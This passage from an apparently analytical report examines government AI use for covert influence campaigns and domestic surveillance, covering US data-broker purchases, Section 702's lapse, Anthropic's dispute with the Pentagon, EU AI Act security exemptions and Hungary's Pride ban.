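It is hard to keep foreign and American audiences separate on the internet. A post written for Filipinos can reach their relatives in California. The command's request raises a more serious problem, because the people who have done most to discredit American influence campaigns include researchers at Stanford and reporters in the United States. Software that profiled critics and wrote messages to change their minds would have to exclude these people, and the published extracts don't explain how it would recognise them.

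### Closing the offices that watched for foreign campaigns

In 2025 the Trump administration dismantled most of the civilian offices that tracked foreign influence operations. In February Attorney General Pam Bondi dissolved the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, a team of about 30 that had passed intelligence on foreign spies' activity to social media companies. The same week, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps states protect elections, put staff who worked on disinformation on leave. In April Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department's office for countering foreign propaganda and put its roughly 40 employees on leave. In August the Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced it was ending its Foreign Malign Influence Center, which it called redundant, and moved the centre's main duties elsewhere.

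The administration's main argument was that these programmes censored Americans. Rubio said the State Department office had been used to "actively silence and censor the voices of Americans", but he offered no evidence, according to Security Management's *Trump Administration Shuts Down U.S. Office Tracking and Reporting Foreign Disinformation* (2025). The accusation grew out of the 2020 election. At the urging of election officials from both parties, CISA had told social media companies about posts with false information about voting. Its director, Chris Krebs, then contradicted President Trump's claims of a stolen election, and Trump fired him. Republicans in Congress later attacked the agency's disinformation work as censorship, according to CyberScoop's *CISA election, disinformation officials placed on administrative leave, sources say*.

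A company that the government regulates may not feel free to ignore an official who calls a post false. When opponents of such contacts sued, the Supreme Court ruled in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) that they lacked standing, so it never decided whether officials had violated the Constitution. But this concern applies much more to some of the closed offices than to others. In the days before the 2024 election, the intelligence centre helped warn the public that Russians had made videos purporting to show voter fraud. Such warnings do not remove anyone's posts. The government could have banned officials from contacting platforms about Americans' posts while keeping the analysts who watch foreign spies. CISA's former executive director told Congress that its disinformation work had cost less than $2 million, out of a budget of about $3 billion.

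The Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) argues that the cuts left the country exposed, and that they fragmented the intelligence centre's duties across several offices. General Tim Haugh, who ran Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, until Trump fired him in April 2025, told CNN that the government now has fewer ways to expose or punish foreign campaigns. It still has some. Weeks before the 2024 election, Cyber Command attacked the servers of Russian companies that were spreading false stories in swing states, and one source told CNN that this slowed them down. The FBI says it still investigates attempts to interfere in elections.

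Republicans might gain if the closures leave Russian operations unexposed, because American intelligence officials judged that Russia's efforts in 2024 mostly favoured Trump and Iran's mostly favoured Kamala Harris. However, the intelligence office had also exposed an Iranian effort against Trump, and his own first administration had created the FBI team. A former senior FBI official told CNN that Trump has been taking revenge ever since James Comey, then the bureau's director, embarrassed him in 2017 by briefing him on a dossier of salacious claims about him. That explanation fits the order of events better than a calculation about future elections does. There is no sign that the Pentagon's own campaigns had anything to do with the closures.

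As a result, private companies now issue more of the public warnings. OpenAI, for example, revealed the Dark Clark operation in October 2026, a month before the midterms. It can expose only operators who use its models, and it chooses what to publish.

### Why a military may not want general rules

Some rules that would restrain foreign propagandists would also restrain the Pentagon's contractors. One example is a law requiring everyone who pays to promote political material online to identify themselves clearly. Meta had already flagged several advertisements for the seven sites because they lacked a required disclaimer. Readers in Lebanon or Bolivia would probably trust the sites' stories much less if "United States Department of Defense" appeared above each one. Similarly, a law requiring AI companies to refuse requests for covert persuasion would apply to the firm that built the Special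 Operations Command's agents.

A government can write a security exemption instead, which is easier than opposing the whole law. But a platform's detection software can't tell which fake accounts are exempt, so the military must either reveal its accounts to the company or risk losing them. It has revealed accounts before. In December 2022 the journalist Lee Fang reported that Central Command had asked Twitter in 2017 to protect a list of its Arabic-language accounts from the company's spam and abuse filters, and that Twitter agreed. Some of those accounts later hid their link to the military. Platforms can grant such private requests only if they have discretion, which a strict law would remove.

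This is a reason to expect resistance, but it isn't evidence that any took place. The armed forces played no visible part in the disputes over campaign deepfakes. The bill sponsored by Senators Klobuchar and Hawley concerns American candidates and would barely affect operations abroad. So the military's programmes probably don't explain why the United States has no federal rule on campaign advertisements. They are more likely to matter if Congress takes up a law on covert AI persuasion in general, or if other countries propose a treaty.

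### Do rivals leave no choice?

Defenders of the programmes say that the United States can't stop while its rivals continue. William Marcellino of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the military, told The Intercept that China and Russia already run AI-enabled campaigns on a large scale and that countering them "likely requires AI at-scale responses". Documents leaked from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, support his claim about China. They suggest that the company targeted Taiwan's 2024 election with a wave of social media posts. The company had also compiled profiles of at least 117 members of Congress.

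Foreign propaganda doesn't clearly justify answering with deception. A Filipino who has read a false Chinese post is no better informed after reading a false American one. Cyber Command attacked the Russian companies' servers, and the State Department's office published intelligence about Russian meddling. Both actions countered propaganda without deceiving the public it was aimed at. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says that software built to answer hostile propaganda can produce it just as well. A defensive purpose therefore doesn't limit how the buyer uses the software later.

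Emerson Brooking, a former Pentagon adviser, objects that such campaigns seldom work. He told The Intercept that past American efforts had been embarrassing or counterproductive when the public learned of them, and that AI "tends to make these campaigns stupider, not more effective". He expects officers who know little about a country to rely on models that produce the answers the officers want.

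The record mostly supports him where operators post in bulk from accounts nobody follows, as they did in 2022 and as China did against Takaichi. The Special Operations Command asked for something close to this, since its document describes a shortage of staff to write replies as the main obstacle. In the Rybar case, the shortage was of followers, and making text easier to produce doesn't help much with that.

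Other methods have done better, so "rarely works" is too reassuring as a general rule. Dark Clark placed its material through a think tank with real employees, and Entorno Diario bought its readers. Private conversation may prove more effective than either. Anthropic found operators linked to an Iranian exile opposition group who had Claude copy an activist's style from about 8,400 of his Telegram posts and then talk politics with his contacts, who apparently did not know. This gets people to answer, because they think they are talking to a friend. Nobody has measured how much it changed their opinions.

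### Why states find it hard to agree to stop

Governments could agree to end these campaigns if all of them would be better off without them. In 2017, according to BuzzFeed News, Russia offered the United States a pact under which neither would interfere in the other's politics. American officials rejected it, partly because they expected to have to give up supporting democracy groups in Russia. Vladimir Putin publicly made a similar offer in September 2020, which also led to no agreement. The two governments disagree about whether supporting such groups is interference or help for citizens who want it. A site like Al-Fassel, the Arabic one in DiResta's network, would cause the same argument, since the Pentagon could call it journalism with a declared sponsor and Iran could call it a covert operation.

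Verification would be at least as hard. Inspectors can count missile silos from satellite photographs, but a fake account does not exist until someone opens it, and the software that runs it fits on an ordinary computer. Even after a campaign has begun, investigators often can't prove who is behind it. Fittarelli and colleagues considered each alternative explanation and could still only call their conclusion "most likely". OpenAI thought the Iranian articles looked like the work of a company for hire, but didn't name its client.

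Hired companies add to the difficulty, because a government can keep its promise on paper while a contractor breaks it. According to Anthropic, an Istanbul company sold a platform with about a thousand fake accounts for use in Malaysian politics. Citizen Lab's *Counterintelligence for civil society* reports that BlackCore, an Israeli firm, trained government employees in Angola and supervised them as they launched their own operation.

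A government that has promised to stop will be tempted to cheat whenever the gain exceeds the harm from exposure multiplied by the chance of it. If the harm would be five times the gain, cheating is worthwhile as long as the chance of being identified is below one in five. Exposure may do very little harm to states that deny everything and control their own press. A government that agreed with Brooking that these campaigns achieve little would be less tempted, since it would lose little by giving them up. But commanders who ask for AI agents evidently expect more from them than he does.

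The United States could forbid its own forces to spread false medical claims in any country without an international agreement or inspectors, whatever China does, and would lose very little that its generals could defend in public. Kahl's 2022 review was a step in that direction, but it was an internal order that a later under-secretary can reverse without telling anyone outside the Pentagon. Congress could add such a ban to the 2020 act and require the military to report on its compliance in the quarterly briefings it already gives.

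## United States: AI surveillance at home with purchased data

Congress has barred the military from aiming propaganda at Americans, but the military can still buy records of where Americans go and what they read. The FBI, the intelligence agencies and the immigration authorities can buy them too. Members of both parties have tried to stop these purchases since at least 2021, but Democratic and Republican presidents have resisted.

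### How a purchase replaces a warrant

Suppose the police want to know where a man's phone was last month. Since *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), they have needed a warrant to get the records from his phone company, which means persuading a judge that they will probably find evidence of a crime. But a weather app on the same phone may have recorded his movements more precisely and sold them to a data broker, a company that collects and resells personal information. The police can buy them from the broker without going to a judge. A 1986 privacy law restricts what phone and internet companies may give the government, but Congress wrote it before anyone sold phone locations, and it does not cover brokers.

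Government lawyers argue that the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans from unreasonable searches, does not apply to something anyone can buy. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for purchased data. According to The Verge, agencies treat this data like public information, however sensitive it is. The gap extends beyond location data. An agency needs a judge's authorisation to demand someone's financial records, but it can buy a profile that combines their utility bills, car registration, credit information and past addresses without one, according to Tech Policy Press (2026).

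Avril Haines, President Biden's director of national intelligence, set up a panel of advisers on commercially available information, and her office declassified its report in June 2023. According to *ODNI Report Reveals 'Significant' Privacy Concerns for U.S. Citizens* (Pompilio, 2023), the panel found that the intelligence agencies were collecting a "significant amount" of this data. It wrote that the data covers nearly everyone, and that agencies could once have obtained such data, if at all, only by targeting a particular person for a reason (quoted in The Washington Times, 2023). The panel also advised the agencies to catalogue what they were buying, so they evidently had no complete list.

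Surveillance used to be limited to chosen targets, partly because profiling each person took so much work. An analyst who needs a day to assemble one person's bills, movements and browsing into a profile would need about four years to assemble a thousand. Software that can build those thousand profiles in an afternoon removes the need to start with a suspect. An agency can search for everyone who visited a certain mosque and later travelled to a certain city, then choose its suspects from the results. In a 2024 statement on its new rules, Haines's office raised the same concern as Amodei about combining data that seems harmless. Language models can also guess facts that are not in the purchased data, such as a person's politics.

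Haines's 2024 rules required agencies to take more care with sensitive purchased data but did not require a warrant, and a later director can withdraw them.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has repeatedly bought phone location data. In 2023 the Homeland Security Department's inspector general found that ICE and two other agencies in the department had done so without completing the privacy assessments the law requires. In 2025 ICE bought access to Webloc, a tool that lets an agent mark an area on a map and list the phones that were there. In 2026 it asked companies about "commercial Big Data and Ad Tech" tools for investigations, according to I Am Not the Product (2026), a privacy site. Ad tech is the software that auctions advertising space on phones, and it circulates each phone's identifying number, often with its location. These records usually don't include names, but Bill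 Budington of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, notes that they show where a phone is at night and during working hours, which is generally enough to identify its owner.

### The ban that passed one chamber

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would forbid police and intelligence agencies to buy data from brokers if they would otherwise need a court order to obtain it. The House passed it in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, with 123 Republicans and 96 Democrats in favour. The Senate never voted on it.

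The Biden White House strongly opposed the bill. It argued that foreign governments and private companies could still buy the same data, so the bill would deny information to the US government without giving Americans more privacy. Others could indeed keep buying the data, which is a good reason to regulate the brokers. It is a weaker reason to let agencies keep buying, because agencies, unlike advertisers, can arrest or deport people.

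Sheriffs also lobbied Congress, warning in a letter quoted by The Verge that they would "keep score" of who voted for a similar amendment by Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican. The Verge reported that data brokers appeared to be joining the lobbying too, beginning with Relx, the parent company of LexisNexis.

Supporters of the ban have mostly tried to attach it to Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress has to renew. The law, passed in 2008, lets agencies require American phone and internet companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The agencies had 349,823 targets in 2025. When a target writes to an American, the agencies collect that message too, and the FBI can later search the collection for the American's name without a warrant. Critics call this the backdoor search loophole. Like the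 broker loophole, it lets the government read about Americans without a judge's approval, and AI makes the data from both easier to search.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) has an expiry date, so Congress has to debate it every few years. In 2024 a House amendment to require a warrant for searches about Americans failed on a tie, after the Biden administration lobbied against it. Donald Trump, then a candidate, told Republicans to "KILL FISA" because, he said, officials had used it to spy on his campaign. By June 2026, as president, he was arguing that the military "desperately needs" Section 702, according to a quotation that the Senate Republican Leader's office circulated.

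### How Section 702 lapsed

In March 2026 Wyden, Davidson, the Utah Republican Mike Lee and the California Democrat Zoe Lofgren introduced the Government Surveillance Reform Act. According to a summary from Lofgren's office, it would have renewed Section 702 for four years, required a warrant to read Americans' messages except in emergencies, and banned data purchases. The bill stayed in committee.

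House Republican leaders wanted to renew the law without those changes. According to Bill Sponsor (2026), Davidson offered the purchase ban as an amendment on 14 April, and the next day the Rules Committee, which decides what the House may vote on, closed the bill to amendments. Republican rebels then defeated the committee's terms on the floor, and Congress extended the law for ten days.

The committee's next meeting shows how leaders keep a popular change off the floor. House Rules Committee Democrats' *S. 1318* (2026) records three attempts to let the House vote on a warrant requirement proposed by Andy Biggs, an Arizona Republican. On the first, two Republicans, Ralph Norman and Chip Roy, joined the four Democrats, and the motion failed on a 6–6 tie. The second, which specified 30 minutes of debate, failed 5–7 after Norman switched sides. The third, with 40 minutes, failed 4–8 after Roy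 switched too. Both men then voted for the closed terms. The record doesn't give their reasons. The leaders had reason to worry about an open vote, because the same idea had tied in the full House two years earlier.

The House passed a three-year renewal of Section 702 on 29 April, with 42 Democrats in favour and 22 Republicans against (Bloomberg Government, *House Backs Controversial Spy Powers Law After Several Tries*, 2026). The Senate did not accept it, and the House agreed the next day to a stopgap until 12 June. Then the president chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist who had been running a housing finance agency, as acting director of national intelligence. Jim Himes of Connecticut, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a firm supporter of the law, compared giving Pulte such power to giving a machine gun to a five-year-old (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority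 on path to lapse*, 2026).

| Vote | Question | Result | Party split |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, April 2024 | Require a warrant to search for Americans' messages | Failed, 212–212 | 128 Republicans and 84 Democrats for |
| House, April 2024 | Renew Section 702 without that warrant | Passed, 273–147 | 126 Republicans and 147 Democrats for |
| House, April 2024 | Ban agencies from buying data | Passed, 219–199 | 123 Republicans and 96 Democrats for |
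| House, 29 April 2026 | Renew Section 702 for three years without a warrant rule | Passed, 235–191 | 42 Democrats for, 22 Republicans against |
| Senate, 5 June 2026 | Take up a renewal | Failed | Seven Republicans joined Democrats against |
| House, 11 June 2026 | Extend Section 702 briefly, unchanged | Failed, 198–218 | Seven Democrats for, 19 Republicans against |

The two renewals that passed the House are the best ones to compare because neither included a warrant requirement. Under a Democratic president, 88 Republicans voted against renewal, but 22 did so two years later under a Republican president. Democratic votes in favour fell from 147 to 42. Jamie Raskin, a Maryland Democrat, explained his position on the House floor in April 2026 by saying the country would be relying on the FBI director, Kash Patel, "to be the check and balance against Kash Patel", according to NOTUS. Many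 members evidently judge a surveillance power by who holds it, partly out of self-interest and partly as a reasonable response to how much they trust the officials in charge. This fits the idea that a party wants limits on powers its opponents control.

Both administrations opposed a warrant requirement or pressed for renewal without one, which fits the steadier interest of the agencies that advise every president.

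The law's expiry changed little at first. The surveillance court had approved a year of collection in March 2026, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that orders already in force continue until they run out. The Brennan Center says the approval runs out on 17 March 2027. After that, agencies would generally need a court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

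In November 2026, Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, began pushing to renew the law before the new Democratic majorities arrived (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). One plan was to add the renewal to the annual defence bill. On 12 November, more than 25 civil society groups objected and asked for a warrant rule and an end to data purchases. Negotiators had not reached an agreement by 18 November, and the law was still lapsed in early December (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026).

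The most likely explanation for what Himes and Warner did is that they believe the security case, which is substantial. Partisan advantage can't explain it, because they were trying to act sooner when they could have waited two months for a Congress more likely to restrain a Republican president. The government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on Section 702. Defenders also say the abuses have shrunk, and the FBI's searches about Americans did fall from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. But those counts leave out some searches. In October 2025 the Justice Department reported that FBI staff had used a filtering tool to run untracked searches, in violation of the bureau's procedures.

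None of this security case applies directly to purchased data. An agency could keep monitoring every foreign target and still have to get a court order for an Ohioan's location history. Foreign surveillance and purchased data remain tied together largely because a renewal that cannot be amended settles both questions at once.

The purchase ban made more progress in a spending bill. On 13 May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee adopted an amendment by Adriano Espaillat, a New York Democrat, that would stop the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration, the Marshals and the federal firearms agency from spending money on such data (Office of Rep. Adriano Espaillat, *Espaillat, Lofgren, and Wyden Lead Congressional Efforts to Close Data Broker Loophole*, 2026). The amendment covers only agencies that this bill funds. Other bills fund ICE and the Defense Department, so both could keep buying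 the data even if the amendment became law.

### "Any lawful use"

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025. The company had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) summarises the appeals court's account of what followed. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him three days to accept. Amodei refused on 26 February.

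President Trump and Hegseth then accused Anthropic of endangering national security. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", a label the government normally applies to suppliers that might let an enemy into its systems. Three days later the department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, wrote that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. Amodei argued that some of it was legal because the government could buy the data. Both can be right if they mean different things by mass surveillance. Tapping a million phones without court orders is illegal, but buying a million location histories and having a model search them probably isn't, and a government lawyer might not call it surveillance at all.

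The value of "any lawful use" therefore depends on what the law forbids. An analyst who wants to read a citizen's email still needs a judge's approval, so the clause adds almost nothing. But no statute stops him from having a model go through purchased data and list everyone who attended two protests. Only the supplier's refusal does, and the clause removes that obstacle. Because the clause follows the law, the permitted uses widen when Congress repeals a restriction and narrow when it adds one, without a new negotiation. In September 2025 Davidson offered an amendment to the defence bill that would have restricted how the secretary of defence could acquire Americans' location and browsing history (Davidson, 2025, in *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8*). Had Congress adopted it, "any lawful use" would have given the Pentagon much less, and Anthropic would have had less to object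 to.

The department does have internal rules limiting intelligence work on Americans, but the executive branch wrote them and can revise them.

Government officials replied that elected leaders, not vendors, should decide how the military uses its tools. This argument has considerable merit, since voters can remove a president or a member of Congress but not Amodei, and few people would want an aircraft manufacturer to choose the air force's targets. A supplier's limits can also be vague, and a commander needs to know that the software will work even if the company disagrees during an operation about whether a search counts as "mass surveillance". According to Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, Hegseth's central point is that the Pentagon need not depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

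This argument justifies changing suppliers more easily than it justifies the label, a formal finding of risk that also stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. The argument would also be more persuasive if elected officials had settled the question. The only time the full House voted on banning purchases, it voted for the ban, and in April 2026, two months after Hegseth's ultimatum, House leaders blocked a vote on the ban. Contract terms are still a poor substitute for legislation. Anthropic's limit protects Americans only from uses of Claude, does not cover foreigners, and lasts only as long as the company wants it to.

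The department's agreement with OpenAI is strong evidence that it did not fight Anthropic so hard because it planned to search Americans' data. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" just after Anthropic refused, and within days it published added contract language, which the department had agreed to, ruling out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, expressly including surveillance with commercially acquired data. That language also refers to existing law, so it may offer weaker protection in a dispute, but a department determined to keep that use open would hardly have accepted it. Officials seem to have objected at least as much to a company holding a veto, and to Anthropic in particular.

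Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different statutes. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful, holding that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk and reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter the model's design to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorised. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

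The ruling in Washington allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude and to bar contractors from using it on defence work. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review. The case was about how much freedom the department has to exclude a supplier it distrusts, so its outcome would not change what an agency may buy from a data broker.

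## European Union and Hungary: exemptions for security and police

Unlike the United States, the European Union has a general law on AI. The AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies in all 27 member states and bans some AI manipulation tools. It also exempts much of what the states' armed forces, intelligence services and police might do with them. The member states' governments negotiated these exemptions in private, and journalists have since obtained the minutes.

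### What the AI Act bans

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's wording in force since July 2026. Article 5 bans, among other practices, AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". This ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

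A chatbot that poses as a pensioner's grandson to get her savings would probably meet all of these conditions, but a campaign chatbot that poses as a volunteer probably wouldn't. A regulator would have to show that the campaign chatbot changed how the person voted, and that voting for one lawful party instead of another is a significant harm.

Another ban covers live facial recognition by police in public places. Police may still use it to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. They also need a national law that allows it, an assessment of the effect on fundamental rights, and permission from a judge or independent authority. In an emergency, they can start without permission if they request it within 24 hours.

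Other bans are narrower for the police than for everyone else. The ban on using AI to infer a person's politics or religion from their face or other bodily data does not cover "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". The ban on software that reads emotions applies only in workplaces and schools, so border guards can use it. Police may not rely solely on a profile or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime, but they can combine a prediction with other evidence.

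### What the Act leaves out

Article 2(3) exempts AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" from the whole EU AI Act, "regardless of the type of entity" using them. The Act's ban on manipulation therefore does not apply to these systems. An intelligence service, or a company it hires, could run covert chatbots on its own country's citizens without breaking the Act, though it might well break other laws.

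The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If police use the same cameras to look for both spies and shoplifters, the Act still covers the search for shoplifters. The European Commission's guidelines also call for a narrow reading of the exclusions, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. But the Act's preamble, which the German consultancy DATUREX reproduces, places a system sold for police work outside the Act when someone uses it for national security. A government could therefore take the same software outside the Act by giving a different reason for using it, and it would be the first to judge whether that reason was valid.

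Article 50 requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to a machine, and requires those who publish deepfakes to say that the content is artificial. Neither duty applies to uses that the law authorises for detecting, preventing or prosecuting crime. This exemption is reasonable, since a police chatbot posing as a child to catch abusers would be useless if it disclosed that it was a machine. Makers of evidently satirical or fictional works need only disclose in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The 2024 California law that Judge Mendez struck down was stricter, since it required parodies of candidates to carry a very large label.

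### Which duties apply now

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed some duties and added two bans.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation and live police facial recognition | 2 February 2025, with penalties from 2 August 2025 |
| Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
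| Duties for "high-risk" systems, including those for police, border control and influencing elections | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |

The disclosure duties started on time, with what Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* calls a limited exception. The postponed duties on high-risk systems matter more for surveillance. The Act permits these systems under conditions such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) says the delay covers systems for law enforcement, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also lists biometrics and migration. Public authorities have even longer for some of their systems, until at least 2031 according to Statewatch's *EU’s secretive “security AI” plans need critical, democratic scrutiny, says new report*.

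Lack of capacity and pressure from business explain this delay better than any interest of the security services does. The delay applies equally to software that screens job applicants or assesses credit. According to the text published by the Council of the EU, the burden of compliance had turned out heavier than expected, partly because of problems in setting up the national assessment systems.

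Where the bans already apply, nobody seems to be enforcing them. A year after they took effect, Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any action under them. Responsibility for enforcing them is split among many national bodies, so weak enforcement is a plausible explanation here as well.

### How the exemptions got in

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 with an exemption for exclusively military systems. The broader exemption came from the member states, whose ministers have to agree on EU laws with the European Parliament. In *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, published by the journalists' cooperative Investigate Europe, Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025) analysed more than 100 documents from the closed meetings where the states' ambassadors prepare these laws.

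On 18 November 2022 France's representative told the other ambassadors that the exclusion of security and defence from the AI Act "must be maintained at all costs". France wanted it to cover any authority acting for national security, not only the military. Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria later supported the French position. Four or more states with over 35 per cent of the EU's population can block a law. These nine states have over 40 per cent, so they could have blocked the Act if it lacked the exclusion they wanted. The member states adopted their joint position on 6 December 2022, according to European Sources Online.

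The police exceptions came later, while the states were negotiating with the Parliament in the autumn of 2023. Different governments asked for different ones:

- Spain's ambassador called predictive policing an important tool in October. Spain and the Netherlands were the only member states that admitted using it. Ireland, the Czech Republic and Finland also opposed a complete ban.
- France wrote on 24 November that police should still be able to search for people by signs of religious belief or political opinion, such as a badge, if they were involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk.
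- France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary wanted a longer list of crimes that would justify live facial recognition.
- Greece demanded that prisons and border zones be excluded from any ban.

Dragoș Tudorache, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, said it wanted a "hard ban" where the states were asking for exemptions, according to Biometric Update's *AI Act exemptions, cut-outs and broad mandates top issues*. The final talks began on 6 December 2023. An official who was there told Maggiore and colleagues that the exhausted negotiators reached the prohibitions only at six in the morning, after a night of bargaining. A source in the Parliament called the fight over national security one of the toughest and said "we lost it".

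The minutes show a government asking for a gap, and the final text contains a very similar one. The clause on categorising biometric data matches France's letter about badges especially closely. Most accusations of strategic non-regulation lack this kind of evidence. The records also show that governments were protecting tools their police and intelligence services used or hoped to use, and those services remain after elections. Nothing in the published extracts suggests that any of these governments was thinking of its own party's campaign, or of persuasive AI at all. Article 2(3) is broad enough to exempt covert influence operations too, though perhaps no one asked for that.

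France also had a commercial motive. It is home to Mistral AI, Europe's best-known developer of language models, and on 15 November 2023 the French delegation warned that companies might move to places where fundamental rights "did not play a role" if the rules were too strict. The documents don't separate this motive from the security one.

### Do the treaties require it?

The governments argue that the EU has no legal say in the matter because, under its founding treaty, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". They also argue that, in practice, an intelligence service that had to register its software in a database and explain what it was for would be informing the people it watches.

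Critics reply that the EU's highest court has rejected the broad version of the treaty argument. In 2020 it ruled that a state cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security when it orders telephone companies to keep or hand over customer data. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told Maggiore and colleagues that under the court's rulings, private companies doing security work remain subject to EU law and a state must justify any exception. According to Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*, the member states responded in 2021 by trying to add an exemption for both public and private actors to a planned law on the privacy of communications. That law never passed, but the AI Act contains nearly the same words.

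The treaty therefore explains only part of Article 2(3). Its opening sentence, which leaves the states' powers over national security untouched, more or less repeats the treaty. The words "regardless of the type of entity" go further, because they also exempt the companies that build and run these systems. The states could have exempted only their own agencies and kept suppliers under the Act, with some allowance for secrecy, but they chose wording that answered a court ruling they disliked.

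The other objection is that "national security" is too vague. EUobserver's *The AI Act should not contain exemptions for 'national security'*, an opinion article by a campaigner for civil society groups, points out that the term has no agreed definition, so it is open to abuse. Maggiore and colleagues suggest that police could now freely use AI surveillance on climate protests if they had national security concerns. That goes somewhat too far, since the exemption covers only systems used "exclusively" for such purposes, and a court could reject the claim. Verfassungsblog expects other laws, and the difficulty of telling national security from ordinary public security, to limit the exemption's effect. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, says that an exception in the AI Act doesn't make a practice legal, because national constitutions still protect people. Rosamunde van Brakel of the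 Vrije Universiteit Brussel replies that this protection mostly comes after the violation, and that the people affected are often the least able to complain.

The first international treaty on AI contains a similar exemption. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted the treaty in May 2024. The Commission negotiated on behalf of the EU's members and could hardly have accepted a narrower exemption than the one they had just won in the AI Act. But the United States and Britain also favoured a broad exemption in the negotiations, so the AI Act was probably one influence among several. The treaty lets a country leave out activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", which is looser than the AI Act's "exclusively". However, those activities are expected to respect international human rights law, a condition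 that Article 2(3) doesn't contain.

### Hungary's law against Pride marches

Hungary tested the police rules within weeks of the ban on live facial recognition taking effect in February 2025. In March its parliament, where Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party and its ally had a two-thirds majority, banned Pride marches, relying on a 2021 child protection law that forbade showing homosexuality to minors. ILGA-Europe's *Annual Review 2026 Hungary* (2026) reports that Hungary was the first EU country to outlaw such assemblies, and that the new rules let police fine organisers and participants and use facial recognition to identify them. Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Hungary 2025* adds that police could now use the technology on people suspected of even the most minor offences.

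None of the Act's three exceptions could cover this, since they require a serious crime or a grave threat, and going to a banned march carries a fine. Hungary still had a possible defence, because the ban applies only to live recognition, which includes "limited short delays". If police film a crowd and compare the faces with their database some days later, the ban doesn't apply, and the duties for that kind of search don't start until December 2027.

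Hungary also had no need for the security exemption, and Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* reported that the government had not invoked it. Three rights groups urged the Commission to take legal action against Hungary, but penalties under the ban became available only in August 2025, five weeks after the march. National authorities are mainly responsible for enforcing the ban, and Hungary's would have had to act against their own government.

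The law failed politically before any court could stop it. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: Hungary* records that police banned an LGBT event three times in June 2025, although the organisers had won two appeals in the Supreme Court. Budapest's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, then declared Pride a municipal event. PBS's *Tens of thousands march in the first Budapest Pride* reports that the organisers estimated more than 350,000 people came, making it the largest Pride in the country's history. The police later said they would not fine the participants. So many people had broken the law that identifying them would have achieved little. A smaller march in a provincial town would have offered participants much less protection.

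### The AI-made videos of 2026

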